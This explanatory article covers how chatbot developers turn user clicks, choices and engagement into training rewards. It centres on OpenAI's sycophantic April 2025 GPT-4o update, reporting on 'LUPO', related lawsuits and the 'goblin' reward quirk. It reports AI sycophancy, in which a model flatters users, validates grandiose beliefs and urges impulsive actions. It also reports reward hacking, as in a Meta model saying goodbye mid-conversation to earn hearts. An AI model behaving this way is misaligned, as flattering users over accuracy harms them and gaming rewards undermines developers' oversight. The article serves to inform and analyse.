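# What chatbot developers disclose about training on user feedback

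## How user feedback becomes a reward in chatbot training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, which developers train in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it consists of scoring the model's answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores are based on what users click, choose or do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a score of this kind probably helped make an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time, too eager to please. OpenAI did not publish the full list of scores or the weight of each. To judge how much users' approval affects a model, outsiders would need different information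 depending on where in training that approval enters.

### From text predictor to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has post-trained several open models, shows the effect of post-training with a single prompt: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, completed the sentence with George W. Bush's name, then continued with text that mentioned both the governor of Florida and John McCain and included stray entries from a list of the year's events. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

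Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers written by people or existing models, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The training objective is still next-word prediction, but on text in question-and-answer form. This teaches the model to answer a question and then stop. The examples do not show which of the model's own answers are better or worse.

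Reinforcement learning supplies that information. The model receives a prompt and writes one or more answers, and one or more reward signals score each answer. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. OpenAI describes its own pipeline in this order, with several weighted reward signals. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the approach, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many more rounds, and their developers have not released the full details.

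A program can set the reward for a mathematics answer by checking the result, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. That takes human judgement, and developers need it for far more answers than anybody could read, so they train a second model to predict it.

### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers commonly train it in one of two ways, depending on whether the judgements come in pairs.

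In the paired case a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, gives each answer a score $r$ and ties the scores to the choice like this:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$. It is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 88% if it scores two points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ small, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss is large whenever the rejected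 answer has the higher score. The chosen answer is not necessarily correct, since the rater may have picked the less wrong of two.

A thumbs-up has no such partner. The user saw one answer and clicked. Here developers can train a classifier, which estimates the probability $p(x,y)$ that a user who receives answer $y$ in conversation $x$ will click thumbs-up. The loss for each example is

$$-\,c \log p(x,y) - (1-c)\log\big(1-p(x,y)\big)$$

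where $c$ is 1 if the click came and 0 if it did not. The estimated probability can then serve as the reward. Somebody has to decide what counts as a zero: only a thumbs-down, or silence as well? Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a classifier of this type at Meta to predict heart reactions, and counted an answer without a heart as a zero.

Single clicks also leave it unclear what the user was reacting to. A click at the end of a long conversation may reflect the last answer, an earlier one, or the subject of the conversation. To measure how much accuracy is lost without a second answer for comparison, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired judgements from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair at random, labelled the remaining answers 1 or 0, and trained a classifier on them. On new pairs, its accuracy in picking the preferred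 answer was only 3% below that of a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging for the method, but the labels still came from annotators comparing answers, so the test does not measure what happens when the people who click are a small, self-selected group.

### Adding the rewards together

With several reward components in hand, a developer needs one objective to train on. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum of scores minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

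$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big( \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y) \Big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt from the training set $D$, and $y$ an answer that the model writes to it. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all of these.
- $r_k$ is a reward component, for example helpfulness, safety or predicted thumbs-up, and $w_k$ is its weight.
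- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when $\pi$ often writes things that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would hardly ever have written.
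- $\beta$ sets the price of that drift. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

Lambert gives the objective with a single reward, and the sum extends it to several. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation, and a model trained to maximize the reward model's scores without the penalty can end up writing repetitive or nonsensical text. Real systems may also combine components differently. Han and colleagues gave each component its own set of prompts, so a component's weight acted more like its share of the training than a multiplier on one answer's score.

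An invented example shows how the weight given to predicted approval can change which answer gets the higher reward. A user has made a mistake in a budget and asks for an opinion. Answer A points out the mistake and scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for predicted approval. Answer B praises the budget, mentions the mistake only vaguely, and scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for predicted approval. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.2, A gets the higher reward, 0.84 to 0.68. If the approval weight rises to 0.5, B does, 0.95 to 0.90. B scores higher whenever the approval weight is above about 0.43.

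The penalty then determines how much more likely the answer with the higher total reward becomes. Lambert derives that the model that maximises the objective gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where $R$ is the answer's total reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the lower approval weight multiplies the odds of A over B by about five, and the higher weight multiplies the odds of B over A by about 1.6. Knowing that an approval component exists therefore reveals little about its effect, which depends on its weight, the scale of the other scores and the penalty.

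### What users provide and what paid raters provide

Paid raters are the older source of judgements, and developers usually hire them through a data company. Raters follow long written instructions and judge the items they receive, whether or not they care about the question. Users have no instructions, but they asked the question and know what they wanted. The signals they leave differ considerably.

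| Signal | Who gives it, and how often | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater's choice | A hired worker, on every item assigned | Which answer better fits the developer's instructions |
| Thumbs up or down | The few users who bother to click | One answer, for reasons the click does not record |
| Side-by-side choice | Users to whom the product offers two answers | Which answer the user likes better, by any standard |
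| Emoji reaction | Very few users; hearts fall on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages (Han and colleagues) | A feeling, often about the conversation as it closes |
| Follow-up message | Any user who writes again | Mostly the next request; sometimes a complaint, rarely praise |
| Continuing or returning | Every user, without meaning to give feedback | Behaviour with many causes besides the answer |

The side-by-side choice is the form of user feedback most like a rater's work, and it fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly. It can still be noisy. Lambert reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once offered him, and the two had nearly the same content.

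The share of follow-up messages that contain feedback depends on how feedback is defined. *WildReward* (2026) reports on 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to GPT models. A language model sorted the messages and found no explicit feedback in about 82% and negative feedback in 17%, which leaves about 1% for praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, some of them from WildChat, and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages. But they counted a rephrased request or a request for more detail as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the difference. Praise is rare in both studies, so a developer who mines these messages for feedback will find mostly negative feedback.

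Users sometimes praise a model for not refusing improper requests. Liu and colleagues saw this when they read through cases of praise, and they found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic, on an automatic scale, than prompts picked at random. *WildReward* describes users who mark down correct refusals. A paid rater with instructions about refusals could rate a correct one highly. But refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled, and they were about as common among praised answers as among criticised ones. Most negative feedback is about answers that were not good enough.

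Continuing a conversation or coming back the next day is an even less direct sign of what a user thought of an answer. A user may leave because the answer was useless or because it was all they needed, and may return out of satisfaction or habit. Han and colleagues list both behaviours as possible signals, but caution that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays with the product, are much harder to model.

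### Three uses of one click

A developer can do at least three different things with a thumbs-up, and the button looks the same to the user in each case.

User feedback can serve as a reward. The classifier described above learns from users' clicks, its predictions enter the weighted sum, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers that attract clicks.

Developers may use user feedback to filter training data, keeping answers that users liked as examples for fine-tuning and dropping those that users disliked. Liu and colleagues discuss earlier work that trained models towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, and report that this can make a model worse. Clicking thumbs up or down can also make a conversation available for training. On a help page about ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users who have opted out of training that it may still train on an entire conversation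 if they click either button. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after such a click, and may train on chats that users submit this way. What the model learns from the conversation does not have to depend on which button the user clicked. For instance, a developer might give paid raters the prompt that led to a disliked answer.

User feedback can also be a launch metric. In an A/B test, the developer gives a candidate model to a small share of users and compares their clicks with those of users on the current model. OpenAI counts thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the measures in its tests. The clicks help the developer decide which model to release, but they don't change the model's parameters. This also selects for approval, though more weakly than reinforcement learning, because a company compares a handful of candidates this way while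 reinforcement learning makes thousands of small adjustments. A developer can also use the same signal for both training and release decisions. Han and colleagues trained with their heart classifier and proposed using the same score as a check before release.

A company can therefore truthfully deny one use of feedback while practising another, so a denial is informative only if it names the use. A company that says "We do not use thumbs-up data as a reward" could still fine-tune on well-liked conversations or release whichever candidate model users like best. Lambert observes that some applications use in-product choices to train future models, while others use them only for evaluation.

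### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy comes up repeatedly as a failure in discussions of approval as a reward. It means telling users what pleases them, by flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. In an exchange from April 2025 that Lambert quotes, a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases of preference data in general, including the data that developers buy from paid raters, so user clicks are not its only possible source.

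Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what it was meant to encourage. Users of Meta AI often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, and when Han and colleagues optimized a model strongly for predicted hearts, it began to say goodbye in conversations that had not ended. Hearts on farewells had been a fair sign of a pleasant conversation until training rewarded the model for producing farewells. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

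The two can coincide, but they may need different remedies. In the goodbye case, also requiring the answer to be helpful might remove most of the problem. Flattery is harder to fix if users reward it, because a reward model that predicted their clicks more accurately would favour it just as much. Whether favouring flattery counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer meant the thumbs-up to measure.

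## OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025, as the company finished withdrawing the update, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May. In the May post, OpenAI tentatively linked the behaviour to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but gave no figures. Employees have since told journalists that OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before that update, using a different kind of feedback. Most of these employees are unnamed, and none of these accounts gives the weight of any reward.

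### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality". OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle change, and it later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. They started the full rollback on Monday 28 April, and it took about 24 hours.

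OpenAI wrote that besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in a small A/B test before the release liked the new model and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's own testers thought its behaviour felt off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

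Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, also report that OpenAI replaced the April update, which staff called HH, with the version from late March, which they called GG. OpenAI's posts described the restored version as more balanced. But Altman had complained on X, in a message that Fortune quotes, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. If they are right, withdrawing HH did not remove the whole problem, and a reward signal that OpenAI first added in late April cannot explain the flattery in the March model.

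### What OpenAI said about the cause

In the year before the May post, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. For such updates, its engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, to memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations) and to the freshness of the data, among others.

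According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial individually, but each may have helped to make the model sycophantic when combined with the others. One of the changes was "an additional reward signal" based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift". OpenAI published this account, which it called an "early assessment", a week after completing the release.

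OpenAI said that thumbs ratings amplified the model's shift toward sycophancy and that several other changes contributed to it. It did not claim that the ratings alone would have caused the behaviour, or that the update would have been fine without them. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account. They write that various teams examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to training, where the company had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked. They give no source for that sentence. It could reflect a firmer finding that OpenAI reached after May, or the journalists may have condensed the two posts. The words "weighted" and "exchanges" are also vague enough to cover a reward with too high a weight, a fine-tuning set with too many popular conversations, or both.

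OpenAI's own phrase about the primary reward signal's weakened influence is hardly more precise. Suppose a developer's reward weights add up to one, and it adds a new signal with a weight of 0.1. If it scales down the other weights in proportion to keep the total at one, every other signal, including the primary one, loses a tenth of its weight. If it leaves the other weights unchanged, the primary signal keeps its weight, but the new signal can outweigh it when the two favor different answers. Neither description fits memory or fresher data, which aren't rewards, though they might matter in another way. For example, a reward model trained on conversations without memory could be bad at scoring answers full of remembered personal details. OpenAI did not indicate which of these happened.

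OpenAI also didn't explain what it meant by "primary". The primary reward signal could be the one with the largest weight or the one its researchers trusted most. It could come from a reward model trained on paid raters' choices, from automated checks against the Model Spec (OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave), or from a mixture. This is the most important gap because the rest of OpenAI's explanation depends on that signal, which the company says had restrained sycophancy.

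### Old practice or new signal?

In the April post, OpenAI presented thumbs feedback as a routine part of training. It wrote that it teaches its models to apply the principles in its Model Spec by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback", and that its mistake in this update was to focus too much on short-term feedback. In the May post, three days later, it wrote that the update had introduced a reward signal based on the same kind of feedback. A reader of only the April post would conclude that OpenAI had relied too heavily on an existing signal, while the May post reads more naturally as an account of a new one.

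The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had used thumbs data before, but not as a reward. It might have used the ratings only to select training data until April, then brought them into reinforcement learning. Alternatively, thumbs ratings may already have contributed to a reward, perhaps as part of the data for a general reward model, before OpenAI added a separate reward component for them. Or OpenAI, writing the April post during an emergency, may have loosely described a new practice as an established one.

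In its May post, OpenAI listed an attempt to "better incorporate user feedback" among the April changes, which implies that it was already incorporating some sort of feedback. That feedback could have been side-by-side choices rather than thumbs ratings.

How to read the episode depends on whether the thumbs reward was new in April. If it was, the update is close to a before-and-after comparison, though an imperfect one because memory and data changed at the same time. If OpenAI had been rewarding thumbs-ups for longer, then GG had also learned from them, and going back to GG only reduced the influence of that feedback without removing it. Altman's remark about more than one update fits the longer history better, but it is weak evidence because a model can also learn flattery from the judgements of paid raters.

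### What the posts contain and what they omit

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| What did it reward? | Correctness, helpfulness, agreement with the Model Spec, safety, whether users like the answer, "and so on" | The full list, and the identity of the primary reward signal |
| How much did each signal count? | That the relative weights shape the final behaviour | The weights, the scale of each score, and any change to them in April |
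| How did clicks become a reward? | That thumbs-up and thumbs-down data were the source | Whether a separate model predicted the clicks, and how it treated answers without a click |
| How much feedback did it use? | Nothing | The number of clicks and users, and the period they came from |
| What caused the sycophancy? | An early assessment that blames several changes in combination | Any ablation, and any measurement of sycophancy before and after |
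| What happened to the signal? | That OpenAI withdrew the update and was revising how it uses feedback | Whether it trained later models on the signal, and with what weight |

How OpenAI treated answers that received no click could change what the reward measures. If it counted only thumbs-downs as failures, the reward would separate answers that delighted somebody from answers that annoyed somebody. If it also counted silence as a failure, as Han and colleagues did with hearts at Meta, a correct but unremarkable answer would score almost as badly as a wrong one. The second design pushes a model much harder towards answers that prompt people to click. In the May post, OpenAI defended the signal by noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is a fair reason to treat thumbs-downs as complaints, but it doesn't address what happens when a model learns to get thumbs-ups.

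OpenAI has published no ablation of the update, though its own procedure should have left it with much of the material for one. The company wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, so it must have had some results for the feedback change on its own. Those results probably didn't cover sycophancy, since OpenAI admits that its release checks included no evaluation for it. But if the company kept the intermediate models, it could have run such an evaluation on them afterwards and measured how much more sycophantic the model became with the thumbs signal alone, with memory alone, and with all the changes together.

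Outsiders cannot do this. HH was in ChatGPT for less than a week, and The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026. Even while the model was available, an outsider could have measured how often it flattered people but could not have traced the flattery to one reward.

In the April post, OpenAI also said it was revising its methods "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", a phrase the post did not define. The company could measure satisfaction by asking people a month later whether the advice had been good, or by counting how many of them still used ChatGPT. These measures would reward different behaviour, because a model that encourages emotional dependence may do well on the count and badly on the survey. OpenAI did not return to the phrase in the May post, where its commitments concern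 testing and communication. It said it would treat personality problems as grounds to block a release, add sycophancy to its evaluations, let volunteers try new models earlier, and explain known limitations when it announced an update. It did not commit to publishing reward signals or weights.

OpenAI still deserves credit for the May post. Within days, it named a specific training signal, conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and admitted that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts. These disclosures were unflattering, and plaintiffs have since quoted the company's explanations in court, so it had reasons to publish less. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, annotated the post passage by passage and highlighted the reward-signal explanation. He also took OpenAI's description of its informal "vibe checks" as more evidence that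 the whole AI industry relies on vibes.

Most of the detail in OpenAI's account is about how the company assembles and reviews an update, and readers can compare some of it with employees' accounts. OpenAI gives no numbers and cites no experiments to support its causal explanation. Given what other studies have found about approval as a reward, outsiders can judge the explanation plausible, but they can't confirm it. Embarrassing admissions are usually more believable than boasts, but this one could still be incomplete or wrong, particularly since OpenAI itself described it as early.

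### Side-by-side choices and "LUPO"

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a second kind of user feedback in GPT-4o's training. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. According to passages that ziyunli copied into a page of notes under the article's title, GPT-4o did so well with people in large part because of "user signals", which were distilled from the answers people preferred in head-to-head comparisons. ChatGPT would show these comparisons millions of times a day. People involved in model training told the reporters that the approach was known internally as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

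This signal is different from the one in OpenAI's May post, which describes thumbs ratings as the source of the reward and lists side-by-side comparisons only among the measures in A/B tests. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI also trained on the comparisons, and had done so with GPT-4o before its first release in May 2024. If so, the company left an older and perhaps larger user-feedback signal out of its explanation. However, OpenAI never wrote that thumbs ratings were its only way to learn whether users like its answers, and "Do users like them" is on its general list of things it considers when it rewards answers.

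The reporting also doesn't explain how the comparisons entered training. "Distillation" might mean a reward model fitted to users' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The name LUPO also resembles that of direct preference optimization, a widely used method that trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. LUPO may even have contributed to the primary reward signal, which OpenAI credits with restraining sycophancy. OpenAI's posts and the quoted passages don't rule this out.

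According to the same article, versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals before the model's release showed little improvement on its internal tests of science or reasoning. The article also says that engineers nevertheless kept relying on the signals for later updates because the model was popular, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make it unsafe. If the test results are right, the model learned something from the signals that users rewarded and capability tests did not measure. That might have been warmth, clarity or flattery, so the results don't establish that the signals were harmful. They do suggest that tests of science or reasoning would not have shown OpenAI what the model was learning from the signals.

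At the time of the rollback, Fortune quoted an outside commentator who wrote that more flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Each comparison records which of two answers a user prefers at one moment and doesn't capture how they will feel after many compliments. A reward model could therefore predict each choice accurately, yet training on its scores could still produce an assistant that people came to dislike. OpenAI described much the same problem in its April post, saying it had focused on short-term feedback and neglected how users' interactions evolve.

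The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, and the quoted passages do not make clear how many of them knew about LUPO or had seen the weights. The Decoder gave a similar description in February 2026, with millions of comparisons between slightly different answers, but it drew largely on later reporting by the Journal and so adds little independent support. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, described concerns on the record that partly match the warnings. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concerns began in 2020 with the companion app Replika, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and she was not describing LUPO.

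OpenAI, in its posts, and the employees agree that the company trained GPT-4o on signs of users' approval and ended up with a model that flattered too much. They disagree about how long this had been going on. OpenAI describes one update in which several changes combined badly, while the employees describe a method that had made the model popular from the start and that engineers kept because it worked. The employees' account would explain why Altman found more than one update too sycophantic, but nobody outside the company can check it without dates and weights.

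### Altman's request for "better use of user signals"

Schechner and colleagues learned about the training signals while reporting on an early December 2025 memo in which Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters understood this as a call for more of a controversial kind of training data, which includes one-click user feedback and replaces professionals' evaluations. They reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. The signals had significantly raised the number of daily active users shown on internal dashboards.

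This evidence is firmer than the reporting on LUPO in one respect, because the Journal obtained the memo and quotes it. But the quotation is short and would fit any of the uses of feedback, whether as a reward, to select training data, or to compare models before release. The reporters interpreted Altman to mean a larger share of training, and they may well be right, since they had sources inside the company.

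Altman also wrote in the memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. LM Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers its users prefer. A company that wants to lead it has an obvious reason to train on side-by-side choices, since the ranking is based on the same kind of choice.

Employees also described a commercial reason. Several told The Information that earlier upgrades had sharply increased usage, but that improvements in the model's intelligence no longer seemed to matter to most users (*How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*). In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report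 that a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Such pressure makes it hard for a company to give up a signal that reliably raises usage, even if it knows what that signal did last time.

### Engagement metrics in post-training

The Information has also reported on engagement metrics, which, unlike clicks and choices, are not users' opinions about an answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarises its article about the growing number of former Meta employees at OpenAI. According to the summary, there were signs that growth targets were beginning to influence OpenAI's research team, and engagement metrics were reportedly taking precedence during post-training, even though the company is supposed to keep research separate from the rest of its business.

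Rewarding engagement could do more harm than rewarding thumbs-ups, since people may keep typing without having judged any answer good. But "taking precedence" could mean that researchers rewarded return visits, that they used return visits to choose between finished models, or only that managers gave the post-training team growth targets and let it choose the methods. The Decoder's example is that ChatGPT had begun to end its answers with several follow-up suggestions. Those suggestions would suit a company that wanted longer conversations, but instructions in the system prompt can produce them without any change to the rewards.

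The sourcing is thin as well. Parekh (2025), in *AI: OpenAI & Meta's revolving doors*, quotes long passages from The Information's article. The article's comparison between OpenAI and Meta rests on conversations with seven current and former employees, and some of its specific claims rest on just one. The OpenAI spokesperson quoted in those passages was responding to concerns about hiring, not post-training, and said that the company looks for "diverse perspectives" and welcomes an "open debate".

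OpenAI has been more direct about engagement as a measure of success. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it also pays attention to "whether users return" because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Turley said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI thus acknowledges tracking return visits, but the public evidence that it rewarded them in training is a single second-hand sentence, qualified with "reportedly".

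### What court filings add

Lawsuits could eventually produce the documents that journalists lack. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court order of 3 February, addresses a petition to coordinate the suits against OpenAI. The Decoder counted 13 of them, brought over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. But plaintiffs write their complaints before they can demand internal records through discovery, so the complaints show what they allege and which public sources they can cite.

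In *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died on 11 April 2025, allege that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy". They make this allegation on information and belief, which means they believe it but have no direct knowledge of it. They are much more exact about OpenAI's written instructions on suicide and self-harm, and date two changes to 8 May 2024 and 12 February 2025, when OpenAI published versions of its Model Spec. OpenAI keeps no comparable public record of the rewards it uses in training, so plaintiffs cannot date changes to them.

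*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of the mother of Alice Carrier, who died on 2 July 2025 at the age of 24, argues that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximize engagement and "knew exactly what it was doing". As support, it quotes OpenAI's April post, which conceded that the company "did not fully account for" how users' interactions evolve over time. The quotation is accurate, but the complaint offers an admission of oversight as evidence of intent. The post better supports the narrower point that by the end of April OpenAI had recognised short-term feedback as a cause of disingenuous answers and had said so publicly.

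HH was in use for a few days. Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released it, and Alice Carrier died about two months after OpenAI withdrew it. The thumbs signal that OpenAI described in the May post could therefore have directly affected the model's final conversations with them only if OpenAI had also trained other versions on it. LUPO is more likely to have done so, if the Journal's sources are right that OpenAI used it in successive updates.

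Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general announced suits against the company on 14 October 2026. The complaints share large identical passages, and many of the accusations resemble claims that Meta had settled in August. The National Law Review expects the main dispute in the coordinated California litigation to be over discovery, with plaintiffs asking for internal safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing and communications about product plans. These documents could show what OpenAI's staff knew about the model's behaviour. To connect that behaviour to a training reward, plaintiffs would also have to ask for the training configurations of successive GPT-4o versions and any tests of the feedback signals in isolation.

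## What developers have said about other reward signals

On 29 April 2026, exactly a year after its first post about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained how a different reward signal had led its models to use goblins in many of their metaphors. The quirk was mostly harmless, but unlike the GPT-4o posts, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes measurements that link a behaviour to one reward component. Developers have also described rewards in system cards (documents about a model's training and safety tests), launch announcements and summaries of training data. They usually say what they rewarded but not how much it counted.

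### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI trained the model with a reward signal meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Choosing it also gave the model a system prompt with instructions to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's references to creatures in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI looked again.

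This time staff examined which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy is prompted to use playful language, which explains part of the difference. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

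OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to analyze answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither word. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins appeared mostly in tasks where scores were high anyway. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and their playfulness may have earned the higher scores. The distinction matters little for the model's behaviour, since training makes the whole answer more likely, including any mention of goblins.

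The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. Even a small difference could have had a large effect. Under the earlier formula for the trained model, with the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, an extra weighted reward of about 0.1 for answers containing "goblin" would multiply the odds of such answers by 2.75, which for a rare word is roughly a 175% rise. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI gave neither the weight nor the penalty, and its 175% figure covers all of ChatGPT.

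### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the creatures became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. A model uses the same parameters for all its personalities, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a rewarded habit stays in the setting where it was rewarded.

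OpenAI also described a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and a later model learns to imitate their style even if nobody still rewards it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when it wasn't using that personality.

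The effects of an approval reward could spread in the same way. If a model trained on thumbs-up ratings writes examples for its successor, the successor can learn to flatter even if its own training never included that reward. Withdrawing a bad update would not be enough if its answers stayed in the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this happened with GPT-4o, but the goblin case shows that developers need to check for it.

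OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention the creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI published on GitHub a few days before it explained the problem. OpenAI's post includes a command for running Codex without the instruction.

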